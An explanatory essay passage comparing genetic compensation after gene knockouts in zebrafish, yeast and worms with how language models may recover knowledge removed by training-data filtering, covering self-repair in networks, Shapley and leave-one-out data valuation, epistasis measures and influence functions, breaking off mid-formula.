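In *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model*, Diofano, Weinmann and colleagues (2020) ran most of these tests on *bag3*, a gene that muscles need to clear away damaged proteins. 21 percent of embryos that received a *bag3* morpholino responded to touch, compared with 93 percent of those that received a slightly altered version of the morpholino. Mutants without *bag3* responded at a normal rate, 95 percent.

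When the team gave the morpholino to mutants, 96 percent still responded, compared with only 9 percent of their siblings with two normal copies of *bag3*. The muscle damage therefore came from blocking *bag3*. Some of the effect on the heart, however, may have been a side effect of the morpholino. A standard measure of contraction was about 38 percent in mutants given the morpholino, well above the 17 percent in their normal siblings but below the 50 percent the team had measured in untreated mutants.

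The team then looked for a gene that could be compensating for the loss of *bag3*. A related gene, *bag2*, was more active in the mutants. Suppressing *bag2* damaged the heart and muscles of *bag3* mutants but not of normal embryos. Suppressing *upf1* in the mutants, which should prevent the breakdown of faulty messages, stopped *bag2* from rising and caused the same kind of damage. These results are strong evidence that *bag2* was compensating, because suppressing either *bag2* or the trigger for its increase brought back the defect.

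But a mutant can compensate without this mechanism. In *Genetic compensation in a stable slc25a46 mutant zebrafish*, Buglo, Sarmiento and colleagues (2020) used a gene-editing tool to disrupt *slc25a46*, a gene linked to nerve disease. The edited embryos had misshapen motor nerves, and supplying the gene's human mRNA reduced the damage. Four generations later, descendants that all carried one particular mutation had normal nerves. Injecting these descendants with the editing mixture did no harm, and they no longer had the sites it targets.

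Yet the faulty message was about as abundant as the normal one, so its breakdown probably did not trigger the recovery. The activity of many genes had changed, but Buglo and colleagues could not rule out a simpler explanation. Most of the first edited fish died before adulthood, and the survivors may have passed on helpful genetic variants.

Some mutants may look normal because the disabled gene was not needed, so there was no loss to compensate for. *Met regulates endoderm migration in zebrafish* reports a test for compensation in fish with a mutated *hgfa* gene. The related gene *hgfb* had not become more active. Its normal activity might still have been enough to compensate, so the researchers suppressed *hgfb* too. The embryonic tissue they were studying still moved into place normally, which suggests that this movement does not depend on either gene.

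### When a related gene responds but does not rescue

A gene that becomes more active after a mutation may be compensating for it, but the increase alone does not show that it has restored the lost function. In zebrafish with a mutation in *vegfaa*, a gene that helps blood vessels grow, the related gene *vegfab* becomes more active, but the fish still have defective vessels. El-Brolosy and colleagues compared these fish with mutants that made no *vegfaa* messenger RNA, in which *vegfab* does not become more active. Brain arteries grew less well in the mutants without the messenger RNA. So the increase in *vegfab* probably helps, but not enough to make the fish normal.

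Fernandez-Abascal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation*, found an even less consistent response in worms. They studied three mutations in *clh-1*, the gene for a channel that lets chloride through cell membranes. One mutation roughly doubled the activity of a related gene, *clh-4*. Another cut the activity of *clh-4* by about half and that of *clh-2* by more than two thirds. The third changed neither.

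All three kinds of mutant reacted poorly to a touch on the nose, so none of the changes in related genes restored that ability. The mutants did differ in other traits, including number of offspring. Those with no change in related genes averaged 106 offspring and those in which two related genes had become less active averaged 261, compared with 250 for normal worms. If the reduced activity explains this recovery, a cell can compensate by turning related genes down, and someone looking only for increases would miss it. A mutant can also compensate for one trait but not another.

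Compensation can also start or stop as animals and cells mature, so a single measurement can mislead. Salanga and Salanga describe zebrafish with a mutation in *nid1a* whose bodies were too short for the first three days and then gradually became normal, apparently because two related genes took over. In another mutant, the kidneys developed normally only during the larval stage. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* found that the expression of genes related to a mutated one rose in young human nerve cells but not in more mature ones.

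What compensates for a disabled gene is hardest to find when no closely related gene responds. Mice that inherit two faulty copies of the gene *Kit* have nearly normal brains, although the gene is very active there. But when researchers disabled just one copy in the developing nerve cells of otherwise normal mice, the brain was severely underdeveloped. The mice that inherited the faulty copies may have had time to adjust.

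Minei and colleagues looked for the adjustment and found that none of the genes most similar to *Kit* had become more active. At one stage of development, however, the activity of 3,088 other genes had changed. Many of the genes that became less active were involved in making proteins and producing energy. The researchers suggest that a slower metabolism protects the brain cells, but they have not tested this by preventing the slowdown, and it is easy to find a plausible explanation among thousands of changes.

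### Tests that are too narrow

Many knockouts look harmless only because researchers test them under comfortable conditions. Laboratory yeast usually grows in a warm, nutrient-rich broth, where it has little use for genes that help it make scarce nutrients or survive poisons. About 80 percent of gene deletions have no obvious effect in this broth, according to *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast* (Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues, 2008). When the researchers exposed the deletion strains to a wide range of chemicals and other stresses, they found a measurable effect on growth for 97 percent of genes.

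A later study of a different species, *Broad functional profiling of fission yeast proteins using phenomics and machine learning*, gave a similar result. It tested deletions of 3,509 non-essential genes under 131 conditions and reports 103,520 effects in 3,492 of the mutants, an average of about 30 each. Conditions also matter when only one of a gene's two copies is deleted. This slows growth for about 3 percent of yeast genes in ideal conditions, but for 20 percent in other conditions, according to *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Basilicata and Keller Valsecchi, 2021).

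Compensation can still matter, since a duplicate may replace a missing gene well enough in rich broth but not under stress. But given these results, a report of "no effect" is incomplete unless it describes the test.

Adding more tests has a cost, because each one is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a test wrongly reports an effect 1 percent of the time, and a researcher tries a truly harmless deletion under 131 independent conditions. The chance of at least one false alarm is

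1 − 0.99^131 ≈ 0.73

or 73 percent. A researcher who counts every gene with at least one apparent effect therefore needs a stricter threshold or repeated measurements. Otherwise, almost any gene can seem important somewhere.

A harder test may also fail to reveal the loss. Diofano and colleagues' *bag3* mutant embryos passed every test, and showed no damage even in a thick liquid that made their muscles work harder. But from nine months of age, the mutants began dying at a higher rate than normal fish.

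### Mutations that repair the damage

A knockout can also cause a visible defect that disappears over generations. In *The Genomic Landscape of Compensatory Evolution* (2014), Szamecz, Boross and colleagues studied 187 yeast strains that each lacked one gene and grew at least 10 percent more slowly than normal as a result. They grew four separate populations of each strain for about 400 generations, moving a small sample into fresh broth every two days. Any cell that acquired a helpful mutation could outgrow its neighbours.

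Yeast without a harmful deletion also adapts to laboratory life, so the team grew 22 such populations as controls. These improved by an average of 5 percent, while the populations with deletions improved by 23 percent. The researchers counted a strain as compensated if at least one of its four populations improved disproportionately more than the controls. By that standard, 68 percent of the strains compensated within 104 days.

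This is a fairly generous standard. If every population had an independent one-in-four chance of compensating, the share of strains with at least one success would be

1 − 0.75^4 ≈ 0.68

which matches the reported figure. In reality some deletions were easier to overcome than others, and strains that started with worse defects were more likely to recover. But the calculation shows that 68 percent of strains compensating does not mean that 68 percent of populations did.

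Duplicate genes contributed surprisingly little to recovery. Only a quarter of the genes whose loss was compensated had a duplicate, even on a generous definition, and having one did not make recovery more likely. The team sequenced the genomes of 41 evolved populations and found one clear case of repair through a duplicate, in which yeast without *RPL6B* had gained extra copies of the chromosome region that carries *RPL6A*. In the other populations, the new mutations were usually in genes with functions related to the lost gene's, and populations that had lost the same gene rarely had mutations in the same genes.

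The team tested whether such mutations were repairs by putting a deleted gene, *MDM34*, back into four recovered populations. In three of them, the accumulated mutations were harmful once the gene was restored, so they had helped only because it was missing. But *Modular epistasis and the compensatory evolution of gene deletion mutants* describes a similar experiment with 37 deletion strains, in which many of the new mutations also helped yeast with no deleted genes. Crediting every later improvement to compensation would therefore overestimate its effect.

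Researchers also disagree about how some of the repairs work. Szamecz and colleagues found 21 mutations that cut a gene short. They suggested that losing a second gene can sometimes offset the loss of the first, and confirmed this for one pair of genes. *The Adaptive Landscape of Genetic Interaction Network Has No Impact* compared such mutations with measurements of yeast strains missing two genes and found that the second loss was usually neutral and very rarely helpful.

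The recovered yeast still differed from the original. Where a deletion had changed the activity of other genes, typically only 10 to 30 percent of those genes moved substantially back towards normal. One mutation that made up for the loss of *MDM34* worked only when the broth was not acidic. When the researchers tested recovered populations in 14 environments, growth had improved in 52 percent of the pairings of population and environment but worsened in 8 percent.

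Repairs can also change which further gene losses the yeast can survive. In *Global genetic rewiring during compensatory evolution in the yeast polarity network*, Kingma, Glazenburg and colleagues (2026) studied a strain that had recovered from a defect in how cells establish a direction of growth. They disrupted genes throughout the strain's genome and found that its tolerance to losing many of them had changed, including genes with no clear connection to the original defect.

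## Which parts of the biology carry over to training on data?

Machine-learning researchers already compare experiments on trained models to gene knockouts. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes disabling one small component of a language model to see what changes, and calls this loosely similar to a genetic knockout. Data filtering instead removes text the model would have learned from, so the counterpart of a gene is a source of training text, such as all the pages about one subject.

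| In biology | In training on data | Where the pair fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Source of training text | A gene has fairly clear boundaries. The experimenter decides where a source of text ends, and one page can teach many unrelated things. |
| Paralog | Another source that teaches the same thing | A cell can make more of a paralog's protein when it needs to. The amount of remaining text is fixed. |
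| Phenotype | Test score | An organism has to live with all its traits at once. A test samples a few abilities, and a model that fails it keeps running. |
| Later evolution | Later training | Mutations arise at random and selection keeps the useful ones. Training calculates how to change each weight, and the new text may simply contain the missing knowledge. |

The comparison works fairly well for timing. A filtered model resembles a knockout organism, since one develops without the data and the other without the gene from the start. Disabling part of a trained model is more like a knockdown, in which a system that developed normally suddenly loses something. Knockouts and knockdowns of the same zebrafish gene often gave different results, so results from models with a disabled part may not apply to filtered ones.

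Sequence similarity is a weak guide to which paralogs compensate for each other. Venkatesh and colleagues found that in tumours, compensating pairs were more alike in sequence than other pairs, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Similar wording is probably a poor guide to whether one page can substitute for another, too, because two pages can share most of their vocabulary but no facts. Some proteins also become scarcer when their paralog is lost. Something loosely similar may happen with text. If a filter removes the page that explains a technical term, a model may learn less from other pages that use the term without explaining it.

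### Spare copies and different routes

Biologists distinguish two ways one part can stand in for another, redundancy and degeneracy. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) defines redundancy as duplication, where the parts are interchangeable. Degeneracy means that parts which are not interchangeable can still produce the same result. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally collected examples of degeneracy from throughout biology in a 2001 review.

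A jellyfish has many nerve cells that each generate its swimming rhythm, and *Degeneracy*, an article on how such overlaps make organisms robust, calls these cells redundant. The yeast proteins Hst1p and Sir2p are closer to degenerate, because they normally do different jobs but one can partly replace the other.

Both occur in training data. Suppose a filter is meant to remove the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Pages it misses may restate the fact in different words or in French. These are close to spare copies, although a French page also teaches some French. A model might also read that the Australian parliament meets in Canberra, and learn from text about other countries that parliaments usually meet in the capital. Neither statement contains the fact, and each is useful for other things, but together they make Canberra a good guess for the capital.

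A restatement is direct evidence, so only the second route is compensation. Removing spare copies does little harm because, by definition, they teach nothing else, but if the statements about parliaments were removed, the model would lose ordinary political knowledge.

Spare copies also tend to share weaknesses. *Degeneracy* describes redundancy as protection against only a very specific type of disturbance. Exact copies of a page, for example, all get the same score from a filter, so it removes either all of them or none. If the filter has a 90 percent chance of catching the page, there is a 10 percent chance that the fact survives in all ten copies. Now suppose that ten pages state the fact in different words, and the filter has an independent 90 percent chance of catching each. The chance that at least one survives is

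1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

or 65 percent. Real pages fall somewhere between these extremes.

Degenerate routes stop giving the same answers when conditions change. The rule about parliaments gives the right answer for Australia but the wrong one for the Netherlands, where parliament meets in The Hague and the capital is Amsterdam. A model that relied on the rule could match an unfiltered model on most capitals and fail on the exceptions. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* cites work by Huang and colleagues that measures how differently trained networks respond to inputs unlike their training data. The same kind of test could help show whether a filtered model reached its answers by a different route.

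### The missing error signal

The main argument against the comparison with biology is that filtering out a text also removes the model's errors in predicting it. Training changes a model's weights only in response to errors on the text in its corpus. If the corpus contains no medicine, not knowing medicine causes no errors during training, so nothing pushes the model to learn it in some other way.

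A cell that loses a gene still needs what the gene did, and it grows slowly or dies if it can't manage without it. In yeast, the paralogs that responded to a loss did so only when the cell needed the missing function. Perfectly filtering out dangerous data would be like removing both a gene and the cell's need for it.

This is an argument from how training works, not an experimental result. It also has an exception, because the remaining text may still reward the ability. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next word a raw score. If the word that actually comes next had probability p, training pushes its raw score up in proportion to

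1 − p

Suppose two sources mention Canberra as the capital of Australia. A model that has learned the fact from the first might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 when it reaches the second. The push from training toward that word is one minus its probability, or 0.1. Without the first source, the probability might be only 0.2 and the push would be 0.8, eight times as strong. The model therefore learns more from the second source, even though its text is unchanged. This is the closest analogue in training to a paralog becoming more active. It happens only if the remaining text contains words that the missing knowledge would make easier to predict.

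The argument also doesn't rule out abilities that a model learns as by-products. A child who has learned to add can add two numbers that appeared in no exercise. Likewise, a model can learn a general rule because it helps with the remaining text, and then apply it to cases that the filter removed. So the argument is strong against the idea that a model will respond to a gap in its data, but much weaker against the idea that the remaining text may already teach the model what the filter was meant to keep out.

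Experiments on copying allow a partial test, because researchers can keep a text and discard only the errors. Language models contain attention heads, small components that let the model use other words in a text when processing a given word. Some, called induction heads, help the model copy. If "Dalloway" followed "Mrs" earlier in a novel, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more probable after the next "Mrs".

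Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on ordinary text but ignored its errors on the 31.7 percent of tokens it could have predicted by this kind of copying. After 5,000 training steps, the model correctly continued random sequences it had already seen once 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for an ordinary model. A third model, trained with errors ignored on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, scored 93.5 percent. All three models had read the same text, so the difference came from which errors counted in training.

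Some copying still developed. The model's accuracy was 86 percent below the ordinary model's after 5,000 steps and 66 percent below when training ended at 19,900 steps. The team suggests that part of the copying mechanism is useful for other purposes. An induction head relies on earlier heads that record which word came before, and those earlier heads also help a model assemble words from their pieces. When Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a trained layer containing such heads into an untrained network, some later heads immediately attended to text slightly more like induction heads. So training on the remaining errors had reinforced one component of copying, and part of the rest may have come from the network's random starting weights.

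The model kept abilities related to copying. On 34 tasks that required following the pattern of a few examples, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5 percent, against 20.6 percent for the ordinary model. When the right answer never appeared among the examples, the model scored 22.1 percent, against 15.1 percent for the ordinary model. A developer would hope for a similar result from filtering, with one ability weakened and related abilities preserved.

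Giving a network an ability can also stop it from developing its own version. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a built-in copying module to a language model. In a test with sequences of 128 tokens, the network around the module had 4 induction heads, while ordinary models had 13 to 15. Copying was still just as useful for predicting the text, but the module presumably left few copying errors for the rest of the network to learn from. The RPL22 protein has a similar effect in mice, where it keeps its paralog at a low level. When RPL22 is lost, the paralog's level rises.

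Removing text can slow relearning more than removing only the error signal. Rathi and Radford hid medical words completely from some models. They left the words readable for other models but ignored those models' errors in predicting them. They then trained both kinds of model on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model. The largest models needed about four times as many tokens when the words had been hidden as when they had been left readable.

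The model had therefore learned something from just reading the words. A likely reason is that a model also uses each word as context for predicting the next ones. If a medical word that the model can read helps it predict an ordinary word after it, the model still learns something about the medical word from its errors on the ordinary one.

### When a part is missing but the errors remain

Researchers can also do the reverse and suppress part of a network while it still learns from all its errors. This is closer to a cell that has lost a gene but still needs what the gene did. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this with BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). During normal training, some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. The team added a penalty for attending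 to grammatically related words, to stop these heads from developing, and otherwise trained the model as usual.

They tested grammar with pairs of sentences, only one of which was acceptable. After 100,000 steps the penalised models chose correctly 67 percent of the time and ordinary ones 74 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the penalised models kept about 70 percent of the margin above chance:

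(67 − 50) / (74 − 50) ≈ 0.71

Chen and colleagues conclude that the specialised heads are necessary for complex grammar, but that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some grammatical abilities. We can't tell from the score alone how much of the 71 percent came from these alternatives, because some of the test may never have required the specialised heads.

The penalised models did seem to develop an alternative strategy. They improved abruptly at around 6,000 steps, well before the sharp improvement that ordinary models show between 20,000 and 30,000. Lifting the penalty after 3,000 steps did no harm and gave a slight temporary advantage. But if the team lifted it too late, the models never showed the normal burst of specialisation. The alternative had apparently become established in its place, much as some recovered yeast strains grew less well when researchers restored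 the missing gene.

The best-known case of compensation inside a language model involves no further training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had a 7-billion-parameter model complete factual statements, such as which sport a named player plays. Each layer of a language model adds to a running total that determines the answer. The team replaced the output of one layer of attention heads with its output from unrelated prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer, and other late layers, which normally make the leading answer less probable, did so less strongly. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together made up for about 70 percent of what was lost.

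The model had no chance to learn from the damage, so whatever compensated for it was already there. An earlier explanation, dropout, does not apply because this model was trained without it. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which teaches the network to work without them. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would favour networks that still work when parts fail.

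Later work makes the effect look less like a repair system. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several families of models. They found compensation in all of them, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head. They traced perhaps 30 percent of the compensation to normalisation, a step in which the model divides its running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and what remains gets larger.

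Suppose the right word has a raw score of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5. If removing the head makes the remaining contributions 2 percent larger, the new score is

(10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69

The score has dropped by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so 38 percent of the loss seems to have been repaired, although no other component has responded. This is similar to the chain of enzymes that hardly slows when a cell loses half of one enzyme. In both cases, the damage looks smaller than it is because of how the parts' effects combine mathematically.

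Some apparent repair may also come from corrections that models make even when undamaged. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. This pattern develops during pretraining. In one model it was absent after 5 percent of training and had begun to appear by 21 percent. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

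Suppose one layer adds 10 to a word's score and the next layer routinely subtracts 3 in response. If the first layer is removed, the next layer no longer subtracts 3, so the score falls by only 7. An experimenter who expected it to fall by 10 could count the other 3 as repair.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for complete backup systems in four models and found almost nothing. The study identified the connections the models use to tell living things from objects, then deleted the smallest set that reproduced at least 85 percent of the behaviour on its measure. When it searched the remaining connections for a replacement, the score stayed near zero in all four models. The paper notes that this method could miss a backup spread thinly over many connections. Distributed robustness is hard to find in cells for the same reason.

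These damaged models had all been trained on the full data, and their other components could compensate because they had already learned something relevant. A model trained on filtered data can compensate this way only if it learned something relevant from the remaining text. The Hydra effect is therefore a reason for caution when disabling parts of a model, but only weak evidence that models compensate for missing text.

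### Four conditions that favour compensation

The argument about errors and the distinction between copies and different routes suggest that a model is most likely to compensate for filtered text under four conditions: other sources contain the information, the model can extract it, training on the remaining text rewards the ability, and the ability is general.

If the data left after removal contains nothing relevant to the question, even a very capable model can only guess.

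But a corpus can contain information that training never rewards a model for working out. For example, a collection of composers' biographies contains enough information to count how many composers were born in leap years. Predicting the next word of a biography never requires that count, so training puts little pressure on the model to learn it.

General abilities are more likely to meet both of these conditions. A grammatical rule affects a vast number of sentences, so a filter that removes one construction leaves many others that follow related rules, and a model predicts them better if it has learned what they share. By contrast, if a filter removes every mention of the year a particular village hall opened, the remaining text might narrow down the decade but won't determine the year. Some facts are less arbitrary. For example, a model could identify Paris from its distances to other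 cities.

Finally, the model has to learn the pieces and put them together. If an answer depends on three separate facts, and the model has an independent 80 percent chance of knowing each, it knows all three only about half the time:

0.8^3 ≈ 0.51

The model still has to combine the pieces of information, which is harder than recalling a sentence from its training data. More parameters or longer training could improve both steps, but neither can supply information missing from the corpus.

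A hazardous subject probably includes both general skills and arbitrary details, so these conditions may hold for only some questions on a test. The average score could then fall sharply while the general skills remain largely intact.

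## Why can removing one source of data show no effect?

The obvious way to find out what a source of training text contributes is to leave it out, train the model again and see how far the score drops. That drop is the source's leave-one-out value. Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026), in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, define it as

leave-one-out value of i = U(D) − U(D without i)

where D is all the training data and U is the score of a model trained on it.

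Suppose a model learns the world's capitals from an atlas, a travel guide and a collection of quiz questions. Each source lists every capital, and any one of them is enough to learn them all. Knowing the capitals is worth 12 points on a geography test. If we remove any one source, the model learns the capitals from the other two and its score stays the same. Each source therefore has a leave-one-out value of 0, but removing all three lowers the score by 12 points.

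An experimenter who removed the sources one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, and a developer who filtered out only the atlas would conclude that filtering doesn't work.

### Averaging over every order

Game theory offers a fairer way to divide the 12 points. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Brandsæter and Glad (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply his method to training data, treating whole subsets of the data as the players. They add the subsets one at a time, record how much each one changes the result, and average each subset's effect over all possible orders.

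Three sources can arrive in six orders. The atlas comes first in two of them and raises the score by 12 each time. In the other four, the model has already learned the capitals and the atlas adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore

(12 + 12 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 4

The guide and the quiz also get 4, and the three values add up to 12. Shapley values always add up to the total, so redundant sources still get credit. The general formula is

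φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φ_i is the Shapley value of source i, n is the number of sources, and S runs over every set of sources that leaves out i. |S| is the number of sources in S, and v(S) is the score gained by training on them. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in S arrive before i. The atlas raises the score only when S is empty. The share for the empty set is 0! × 2! / 3! = 1/3, so the atlas's Shapley value is a third of 12, or 4.

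However, a Shapley value of 4 does not show how the sources combine. The table gives four possibilities, each with a total of 12 points.

| How the sources combine | Cost of removing one | Cost of removing two | Cost of removing all three | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 0 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Any two are enough, but one alone teaches nothing | 0 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Each teaches a different third | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
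| The model needs all three | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 |

The second row is plausible for language models, which often retain a fact only after it appears several times in their training data. The Shapley value is the same in every row, so someone planning a filter needs the columns for joint removals.

### What holds for duplicates in general

Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, work out the general case. They divide the training examples into groups, in which any one example teaches everything the group has to teach. If a group has m examples and losing the whole group costs ρ points, then

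leave-one-out value = 0, if m is at least 2

Shapley value = ρ / m

An example contributes something only if it is the first of its group to be added. All m examples are equally likely to be first, so each gets credit for the group's full value in 1/m of the possible orders.

Brajovic and colleagues reach the same result and illustrate it with eight data points in clusters of three, two, two and one. Only the single point has a leave-one-out value above zero. If each cluster has a value of 12, the Shapley values are 4 for each point in the cluster of three, 6 for each point in the clusters of two, and 12 for the single point.

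These values are a poor guide to which data can be removed safely. Deleting the data points with the lowest values first would remove the entire largest cluster and lose 12 points at the third deletion. Yet four data points can be deleted without any loss, two from the largest cluster and one from each pair. A filter designer wants to remove a whole cluster instead, but faces the same difficulty, because a ranking of individual values does not show which sources belong together.

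More precise values don't always help either. Brajovic and colleagues removed images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, starting with those that had the lowest Banzhaf values (a relative of the Shapley value that weights the subsets differently). This worked better than random removal until about half the images were gone. After that, using values estimated from 10,000 trained models worked much worse than random removal, while using rougher estimates from 1,000 models still worked slightly better than random.

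Bai and Zhi's formulas depend on strong assumptions. They require that one example is enough for its whole group, that examples within a group are interchangeable, and that what the model must learn differs only between groups. Only a separate result, about selecting data, also needs groups to have equal size and worth. Bai and Zhi don't expect any of these assumptions to hold exactly. On real image data, differences between groups accounted for only 46 to 74 percent of the variation in what the model had to learn.

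When sources overlap only in part, the leave-one-out value is small instead of zero. Suppose the atlas, the guide and the quiz each omit some countries, and any one source adds 8 points, any two add 11 and all three add 12. Removing one now lowers the score by 1 point, removing two lowers it by 4, and removing all three still lowers it by 12. The single removals do show an effect, but they add up to only 3 of the 12 points. A one-point drop is also easy to miss because random variation in training often hides the effect of a small removal, as Brajovic and colleagues point out.

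Bai and Zhi ran a simulation in which they varied how much the training examples overlapped. They compared two ways of choosing a small training set. One took the examples with the highest individual scores, and the other chose examples one at a time, taking into account what earlier choices already covered. The second method's accuracy was 35 percentage points higher when the examples formed tight groups and 3.5 points higher when the groups were looser. The advantage disappeared when there was almost no grouping left. Individual scores are therefore misleading mainly when the data is redundant. Most of these experiments used small classifiers and images, so the percentages are weak evidence about pretraining, although the arithmetic of duplicates is the same.

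### How geneticists measure a joint loss

Geneticists also found that removing one thing at a time can mislead. *Efficient gene knockout and genetic interaction screening* (Esmaeili Anvar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that screens that disabled single genes failed to identify the MEK and ERK proteins as critical for the growth of cancer cells, because related genes compensated for the disabled one. Researchers therefore disable two genes together and compare the result with what they would expect if the genes acted independently.

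They usually measure fitness, which here means a strain's growth rate divided by that of normal cells. Normal cells have a fitness of 1. *A strategy for extracting and analyzing large-scale quantitative epistatic interaction data* defines the interaction between genes a and b as

ε = W_ab − W_a × W_b

where W_a and W_b are the fitnesses of the single mutants and W_ab is the fitness of the double mutant.

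Suppose yeast has a fitness of 0.98 without one gene and 0.97 without the other. If the genes are unrelated, the double mutant should have a fitness of 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.95. If its fitness is actually 0.40, the interaction is

ε = 0.40 − 0.95 = −0.55

Both single mutants looked almost normal, but the large negative interaction suggests each gene compensated for the loss of the other. An interaction near zero means the genes act independently. A positive interaction means the double mutant grows better than expected, which can happen when both genes help build the same structure and losing one is enough to break it.

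If the double mutant dies, its fitness is 0 and the interaction in this example is −0.95. This is synthetic lethality, as in the earlier example of the yeast genes *RPL6A* and *RPL6B*. *A compendium of synthetic lethal gene pairs* (Harle, Offord and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for double losses that either kill the cell or greatly reduce its fitness, so a fitness of 0.40 could count too, though other geneticists would call that pair synthetic sick.

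Human cells have such pairs too. *A next-generation dual guide CRISPR system for genetic interaction library screening* reports that losing either *CNOT7* or *CNOT8* alone had little or no effect on cell growth, while losing both reduced it significantly. Harle and colleagues found an interaction between these two genes in 25 of 27 cancer cell lines. Doctors already use synthetic lethality against tumours that have lost *BRCA1* or *BRCA2*, genes that help repair DNA. Drugs called PARP inhibitors block another part of DNA repair. They kill the tumour cells but harm healthy cells less, because healthy cells still have working *BRCA* genes.

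Multiplying the two single mutants' fitnesses, as the formula does, is only one way to predict the double mutant's fitness. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* (Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim, 2025) compared it with two alternatives on a collection of more than 20 million yeast strains. One alternative adds the two losses together. The other assumes that the double mutant grows as slowly as the worse single mutant. Among pairs whose healthier single mutant had a fitness of 0.72, the product was typically within 0.01 of the measured fitness. Adding the losses gave predictions about 0.10 too low, and using the worse mutant gave predictions about 0.17 too high. Individual pairs still varied a good deal around the typical value, so a small interaction in one pair may not be meaningful.

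The same formula could be applied to test scores, but only after subtracting what guessing would achieve. Suppose a model scores 65 percent on a test with four options per question, and removing either of two sources lowers the score to 45 percent. Above the guessing rate of 25 percent, the margin has fallen from 40 points to 20, so each removal halves it. If the sources are independent, removing both should leave a quarter of the margin, or 10 points, for a score of 35 percent. Multiplying the raw scores instead gives

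65 × (45/65)² ≈ 31

An experimenter who used the raw scores and then observed 35 percent would wrongly report a positive interaction. Even with the right baseline, test scores may not follow the product rule, which geneticists adopted because it fits data on cell growth.

Testing pairs can also miss redundancy among three sources. In the example with the capitals, removing any two sources has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero, and the effect appears only when all three are removed.

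For three genes, though, the choice of formula can determine whether an interaction counts as positive or negative. Some geneticists subtract the expected fitness from the observed fitness, as above, while others divide the observed fitness by the expected. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025) proved in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* that the two methods always agree on the sign for pairs but can disagree for larger sets. When they reanalysed 7,957 published interactions between three yeast genes, 12 percent changed sign.

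Suppose losing any one of three genes gives a fitness of 0.9, losing any two gives 0.5 and losing all three gives 0.1. To predict the triple loss from the single and double losses, the method based on ratios uses

0.5³ / 0.9³ ≈ 0.17

and the method based on differences uses

3 × 0.9 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.9³ ≈ −0.11

The observed 0.1 is lower than the first prediction and higher than the second. The second prediction is negative, which makes little sense for a growth rate relative to normal, and this supports Chitra and colleagues' argument for using ratios when fitnesses multiply. Anyone who removes three data sources together also has to choose how to predict the combined effect, and should choose before seeing the results.

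### Estimating a removal without retraining

All these measurements require training a new model for every removal, which takes far too much compute to do for each document in a corpus. Influence functions instead estimate the effect from the finished model. They calculate how the best weights would shift if a training example counted very slightly less. The estimate then assumes that the weights would keep moving in the same direction, at the same rate, until the example no longer counted at all.

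Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, give the standard formula for removing an example z:

f(θ without z) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The symbols mean the following:

- N is the number of training examples, and θ is the list of the trained model's weights.
- "θ without z" is the list of weights the model would have if it had trained without z.
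- f is the quantity of interest, such as the model's error on a test question.
- ℓ(z, θ) is the loss, the model's error on the training example z.
- ∇ is the gradient, a list of how quickly a quantity changes as each weight changes. The raised ᵀ turns the list on its side so that it can multiply another list, entry by entry, with the results added up.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the missing pull of z into a shift in the weights.

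Researchers usually estimate the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up the influences of its members. This estimate can be badly wrong, even for a model with a single weight. Suppose such a model gives the same number in answer to every question. Training minimises its squared error, so it learns the average of its training examples. Five of the examples are 0 and five are 10, so the model answers 5. The correct answer to the test question is also 5, so the test error is zero.

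If we remove one of the 10s, the average falls to about 4.44 and the squared test error rises to 0.31. If we remove all five, the average falls to 0 and the error rises to 25. But the estimated influence of each 10 is exactly zero, because the curve of test error is flat at its lowest point. The estimated influence of all five together is the sum of these estimates, so it is also zero.

Heo and colleagues include the curvature that this estimate ignores. For a removed group S, they add the term

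(1 / 2N²) × u_Sᵀ H_f u_S

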